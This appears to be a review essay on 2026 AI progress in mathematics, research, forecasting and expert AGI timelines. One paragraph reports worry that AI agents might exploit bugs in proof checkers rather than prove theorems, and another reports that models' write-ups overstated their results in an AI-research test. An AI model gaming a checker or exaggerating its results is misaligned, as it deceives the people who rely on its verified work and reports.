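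A colouring that satisfies every rule is easy to find if one exists. We pick a colour for one house, follow the rules from house to house, and start again with another colour if the rules clash. This method fails if even the best colouring breaks a few rules, because following one of those rules makes every later choice wrong. The conjecture says that with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell a town where 99% of the rules can hold from one where at most 1% can. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would give us a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

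The result also matters for problems other than puzzles, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known method always achieves at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of these links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

Proofs in this area often represent each colour by a long table of bits, called a code, and add rules that compare its entries. The standard "long code" has one entry for every possible list of k bits, where k is the number of colours. In the table for colour 7, each entry is the seventh bit of its list. A noise test picks a random list, flips each bit with a probability of, say, 1%, and checks whether the entries for the old and new lists agree.

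A genuine table for colour 7 fails this test only when the seventh bit flips, which is 1% of the time. A table filled with the majority bit of each list, which isn't based on a single colour, fails about 6% of the time when there are many colours. Completeness is the guarantee that genuine tables do well, and soundness is the guarantee that tables not based on a single colour do badly.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the messages she sent him. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a strange recursive construction. The code was neither the long code nor the more compact "short code". She still suspected that a more natural code might work.

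So the general strategy was old, but its central object seems to have been new, and it wasn't the one this expert would have chosen. A human team, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students, had also used a new code, in their case to prove a weaker result, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, according to 返朴's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September and hurried to publish his team's work.

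Moshkovitz's remarks are a first impression, and she also complained that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. But her judgment of the code is good evidence, because she knew the alternatives and had no reason to overpraise the work of an AI system that had just solved her problem. The proof also has a Lean version.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

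The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers thin out as we count higher. A standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. The hypothesis implies that for all but fairly small x, the estimate is wrong by less than

√x · ln x / 8π

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far a certain estimate of the number of primes can be from the true count. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate there can be off by at most about 1.1 million, and it is actually off by about 38,000. People had checked a great many such cases, but nobody had proved the hypothesis. Riemann stated it in terms of a function that encodes the primes. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that if the hypothesis is true, every point where this function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from some trivial cases.

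Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, but improved a longstanding bound on the fraction of zeros that lie on the critical line. Claude succeeded in November, with the mathematician Levent Alpöge guiding it. He began with a simpler case and directed the search towards a place where he hoped to combine two ideas, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes him as saying that one key step near the end was Claude's idea, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

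Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code without a paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they checked it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that its conclusion matched the vetted statement, and the proof passed several independently written checkers. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records many of these checks one by one.

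Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he built one of them because AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. He has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Checks this thorough leave no serious doubt about the result.

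### What counts as recombination

Every proof recombines old material in a loose sense, since each step applies a known rule. If this is what critics mean, their objection applies to people too and no result could refute it. The objection is more useful if it means that models solve only problems that can be solved by combining known techniques in a fairly obvious way. Experts who read the proofs should then recognise the methods. But Moshkovitz did not recognise the code, and Gur's view of the VP ≠ VNP proofs also counts against this version of the objection.

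Results that contradicted what most experts had written are also evidence, because a system that repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have got them wrong. The October releases included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that any method for solving a standard logic puzzle with n unknowns must take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. 杨 reports that hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis, and that a Lean version confirms the disproof. Aaronson lists another result, about building quantum operations, that was the opposite of what most people in his field expected.

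The autumn proofs rely heavily on earlier work. The argument for the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, is based on a method that Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem. People may also have contributed more than the author lists indicate. When OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, mathematicians were already sharing rumours about the proof's origin. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

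Even so, the recombination view no longer works as a general description of what models do in mathematics. Quattrociocchi and two colleagues, including Marcus, also denied that the Erdős results showed "domain-general" problem-solving, and proving more theorems cannot settle whether models have that ability. Marcus raised a similar doubt about OpenAI's October results, because he thought the methods behind them might not work outside mathematics.

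His reservation about the Riemann proof, that Claude needed a brilliant mathematician's guidance, applies less to the October results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. People still chose the problems and wrote the prompts.

Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the Riemann hypothesis removes the suspicion that companies were choosing famous problems that happened to suit AI. Yudkowsky says people had named this hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

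### Whether an unreadable proof shows understanding

The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. The independent mathematicians of AGMAI, a group that advises AI companies on such releases, worry about the future of deep human understanding of mathematics. Both points are about human understanding, which is separate from the model's own.

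A correct proof is evidence of some understanding because blind search could not have found it. If a proof needs 1,000 steps and each step has ten reasonable moves, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ paths to try. The proof checker Lean can reject bad paths but doesn't suggest which ones to try, so the model needs some sense of which moves help. That sense has to transfer to problems nobody has solved, at least within mathematics.

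The models are worse at explaining their results than at finding them. Moshkovitz complained of unclear arguments, irrelevant citations and earlier results used without explanation of why they applied. Yet when she asked OpenAI's Astra for reasonable completeness and soundness claims for the new code, it assembled them from statements scattered through the paper. A person would have to follow much of the argument to do that.

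The Riemann proof also became much shorter within days. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves the same theorems and passed all his checks. Some of the reduction may come from tighter code rather than better ideas, and people helped to produce it. But we would expect a reduction like this from a system that could separate the essential steps from the rest. The shorter version also weakens the complaint that the proof will always be too long for anyone to learn from.

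Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers with the help of Claude and two other AI tools. Its 22 November draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others, none of which it proves outright, so there is still no complete, readable explanation. Andrew Sutherland, who ran many of the checks, looks forward to that work, but according to Slashdot, he told Scientific American that perhaps the most important step was "building a machine that can think". The proof alone doesn't establish that such a machine has been built, because a machine could understand number theory very well and little else.

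Where Lean has not checked a proof, the models' own judgement is less reliable. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. 返朴 reports that the next day the company withdrew three and corrected 14 because of sign errors. That is about 2% of the manuscripts, but one day is a short time to find mistakes. Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the results in computer science and related fields, repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean versions "could have issues".

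Models can still help find errors without Lean. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a human mathematician's draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, readers using several AI models reported problems with the proof within hours.

### Research without a perfect checker

Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check any number of attempts without error. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Most research can't be tested that way, because someone has to choose a question, decide which experiments are worth running, and judge whether a noisy result means anything. AI research is somewhere in between, since experiments produce scores but researchers still have to work out what to try next.

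In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well experiments were chosen on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran them, so programming skill could not explain the differences. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts.

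This comparison is demanding because the model had to beat the best human attempt rather than the average one. Models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was smooth, models matched the best human attempts only about three and a half months before Opus 5.5. The result is strong evidence that models do more than carry out experiments people have thought of, though the researchers had already chosen the tasks.

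AI systems did much worse at inventing a new method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to devise an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After spending thousands of dollars on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

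Two newer models did better but had already been exposed to the human method. Neither fully solved the task, which suggests that exposure to an idea isn't enough to make it work. Their prior exposure also shows how quickly such a test becomes outdated.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from work that other researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering. The original researchers then judged the results and rejected both. They might have been biased towards their own answers, but they also knew the questions better than anyone else.

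These studies are compatible, because a model can be better than experts at choosing the next experiment on a well-defined task and still be poor at inventing a method or producing work that specialists accept. The samples are small, at eight tasks, one method and two questions. Kirgis and colleagues published in July, so their agents were probably weaker than those of the autumn, and Opus 5.5 was not one of the two models that failed Epoch AI's test without knowing the answer. Neither failure is good evidence of a lasting limit.

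In the same week that OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, two good models could not reproduce most of the gain from one recent human idea about training. The proof came from a stronger, unreleased model, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference in performance. The rest may be because a model can easily check each step of a proof and learn from every mistake, whereas resource-intensive training experiments give it only a few noisy results.

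### Forecasting contests

Forecasting tests prediction in the ordinary sense. The questions cover many subjects, and models can't have memorised the answers because they don't exist when the models make their forecasts. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

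*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a closer match on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The spring contest was similarly close, but a year before it the professionals had led by 20 points.

Metaculus bases its points on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is also what developers first train language models to improve. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is like giving the true answer 61% when a rival gives it 50%, while a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1%. The gap went from large to negligible in about a year.

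This is good evidence of broad practical judgement, including knowing how confident to be. The models were weak at that in the 2025 study of news sources that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite. It is weaker evidence of causal understanding. A forecaster can predict a city's hospital admissions from its sales of cough syrup without knowing that flu causes both, and would go wrong only if asked what banning the syrup would do.

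Forecasting contests seldom test that kind of question, because they can score only what happens. A conditional question, such as whether admissions will fall if the city bans the syrup, can be scored only if the ban takes place. Even then, the outcome would not isolate the ban's effect, because the city might impose a ban only in an unusually bad flu season. Most contest questions involve predicting from observation, which Judea Pearl calls "seeing", and very few involve predicting the effect of an intervention, which he calls "doing".

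Knowledge of causes probably helps forecasters a lot, especially on questions without a long record to extrapolate. But a bot can also do well by using past frequencies, reading the news quickly, or averaging published forecasts. To separate these skills, researchers could ask bots to predict the unpublished results of randomised experiments, which measure the effects of interventions.

Human forecasters also struggle to predict unprecedented events. According to Yudkowsky, one week before Alpöge released his proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

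## Surveys and forecasts of expert opinion

Most forecasts of AI progress come from surveys of people who work on AI. Critics of scaling often cite one that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. AAAI asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

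### The AAAI survey

AAAI (2025) ran the survey alongside a report by 24 experienced researchers. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. Even if only 150 people answered the AGI question, the sampling error would be about 7 percentage points either way, which leaves a clear majority. It is less clear whether the respondents think like the people who train the largest models.

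The survey question covers every current approach, but press reports described it more narrowly. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models in its headline, and TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes adding computing power and data to current models. The question's wording is also vague, because respondents in early 2025 had to decide whether long reinforcement learning runs, which companies were only starting to scale up, were a current approach or a new one.

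The 76% figure is evidence only about whether scaling would produce AGI. A respondent could think scaling would fail and still expect a new idea to produce AGI within five years. The question also didn't cover whether AI was making progress.

The AAAI report gives some of the reasons for doubt, which The Decoder lists as poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning, the lack of a structured memory of past events, and gaps in causal reasoning. In the survey, 62% of those who answered the question thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit rules and statements. This year's mathematical results partly fit that view because Lean is a symbolic program, but it mostly checked proofs that the models had found. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the report, objected to vast spending on scaling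 without a comparable effort to understand the results, according to TechSpot.

No later survey seems to have repeated the question. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduces a video discussion in which AAAI returned to AGI in December 2025. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a more recent survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can favour that whether or not they think scaling is enough.

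### Later forecasts and their milestones

Other surveys collect predictions of when AI will reach some milestone. The largest survey of researchers covered here is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues. In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. *The AI expectations gap*, by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), compares Anthropic's staff with US adults. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), gives the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario *AI 2027*.

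| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every possible task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AI experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
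| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | AI is able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults, August 2026 | AI is able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The first two rows show how much the wording of the question matters. Machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the researchers' answers to the two questions were 69 years apart. Perhaps "every occupation" made them think of priests and football players, or of how slowly employers change. Quoting only one of these dates leaves out most of the uncertainty.

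The expert panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050. The experts' conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 become overall chances of about 20% and 60%. On these figures, the chance of AGI passes 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a conditional median of 2047.

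The panel also forecast when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when a system first qualifies. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an earlier report after readers objected to how it had presented a question of this type, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

The Anthropic survey concerns a single ability, which a system could have without being able to do most jobs. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, the question was about when AI would be technically capable of the work, whether or not anyone used it. The 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults from an online panel answered the same question in the same month, so neither the milestone nor the date can explain the gap of 52 percentage points between them. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but disagreed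 about how fast it would improve. When the polling company asked 7,613 adults again in late September, the adults' figure had risen from 39% to 44%.

### How quickly forecasts have changed

Researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at everything moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, according to Sandkühler and colleagues. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, hardly changed the forecast dates.

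By November, all the authors thought a harder milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They changed their forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

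It is right to revise a forecast after a surprise, but this one now depends heavily on a single estimate from one company, and METR gave that estimate a wide range. The authors also published quickly and describe their explanation of the earlier miss as highly preliminary.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to beat top experts at virtually everything decades before the expert panel expects it to beat the 90th percentile on most office tasks. The first milestone is harder, so the difference in milestones cannot explain the gap. The panel answered before the autumn's results, which probably accounts for some of it. But in April, Kokotajlo and Lifland already expected rapid automation. They expect AI to speed up AI research so much that progress compounds, and most of the panel apparently did not expect this to happen soon.

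### Four positions on present methods

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes the claim that more computing power will keep making models more capable from the claim that the resulting abilities will eventually amount to general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, mainly disputes the second claim.

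LeCun debated the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind in public in late 2025. One of his standard arguments compares text with sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes per second, that comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that AI must learn from continuous physical data such as video. He adds that the methods used for text don't transfer well, because a model can assign a probability to every possible next token but not to every possible next frame. He therefore wants models to predict an abstract summary of what happens next, without the unpredictable details.

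The byte count is weaker evidence than it looks, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical and most of those bytes carry little new information. Children born blind receive none of them and still develop general intelligence. Continuous data is hard to predict, but recent weather models partly overcome this by generating many possible outcomes. LeCun's argument is strongest for physical skills and vision, where models still make most of their errors on easy questions.

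Brown argued that a simple training goal can produce understanding with enough computing power, much as natural selection produced minds by favouring whatever reproduced. He cited models' success on unseen olympiad problems. The proofs of autumn 2026 strengthen his case that such training can lead to original work, but they are weaker evidence for scaling alone because reinforcement learning and proof checkers also contributed.

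Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a position between these two. In interviews around the start of 2026, he said companies should scale present methods as far as they can, but that AGI might also require one or two breakthroughs. He named continual learning, better long-term memory and more reliable planning among the missing pieces. He still gave AGI about an even chance of arriving by 2030.

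François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI in 2024. He thought they had drawn money and researchers away from better ideas. That December, he accepted that OpenAI's o3 was a real advance in adapting to new tasks, but he still favoured combining neural networks with a search for short programs that explain the data. The best ARC-AGI scores since then only partly support his view. Some highly ranked competition entries write and check programs, but GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model used with memory software, nearly completed the benchmark's third version.

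These positions leave out the possibility that present methods might be unable to reach AGI directly but good enough to produce AI researchers that invent the missing method. This possibility matters a great deal to the AI Futures Project's forecast. To rule it out, a critic needs the stronger claim, also described in the review, that current architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would. Epoch AI's test, in which two models failed to match a recent human idea, offers some support for this claim, but it is only one test, and companies have already replaced those models.

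### How accurate the experts have been

Experts badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the list's seven problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed in November.

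The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better, but still not well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is only 4 percentage points a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, and experts had given it 8.6%.

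Several other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Together they are better evidence about the forecasters than one miss, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. This spring, the panel forecast the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by December, on METR's measure. The median forecasts of its groups ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours, but METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the polling closed.

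Famous public predictions, by contrast, have often expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them by September, and only the one about olympiad gold was right. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about the end of radiology and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the "loudest" predictions, so this is not a fair sample. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75%.

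Researchers may underestimate AI on problems with checkable answers, while the boldest forecasters may overestimate how soon it will replace people at work. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far. Subtracting the 28-year error on mathematics from the panel's forecast of 2050 would therefore be a mistake. The panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the one that takes AI the longest.

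Nobody can yet tell whether the AAAI vote was right, because AGI has not clearly arrived by any method. The failed forecasts about mathematics still weaken the vote somewhat, because people who seriously underestimated what AI would do within two years are less credible when they say what it cannot do at all. The vote is also old for this field, since it came before most of the growth in METR's time horizons.

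### Interests on each side

Anthropic's staff gain financially if investors expect rapid progress, and people who join such a company are likely to have expected it already. But they also know things that outsiders do not. In the survey, 59% of staff said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. We can't tell how much of the 91% reflects this experience and how much reflects self-interest or selection.

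Academics have a reputational interest in concluding that AI is not approaching human-level general intelligence. Many have spent their careers on methods that large networks displaced, and few can afford to train a frontier model. LeCun and Chollet also have a financial interest in that conclusion, because each has founded a company to develop an alternative. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, and a forecast of AGI in 2027 makes a pause seem more urgent.

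A forecaster's interest in the outcome is a reason to check a forecast, but it has been a poor guide to which forecasts were wrong. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies, who had the most to gain from optimism, were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, while superforecasters, who had little at stake, made some of the largest errors. However, he chose which forecasts to score, and many concerned mathematics and programming, where AI improved fastest.

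Experts' reasons for their forecasts are often more useful than the dates they predict, because other people can test the reasons. The AAAI report and Hassabis both say that current systems can't keep learning as people do, though Hassabis has a commercial reason to play down this gap. Researchers could check whether the gap remains by giving a system an unfamiliar job for several months and measuring how much it improves.
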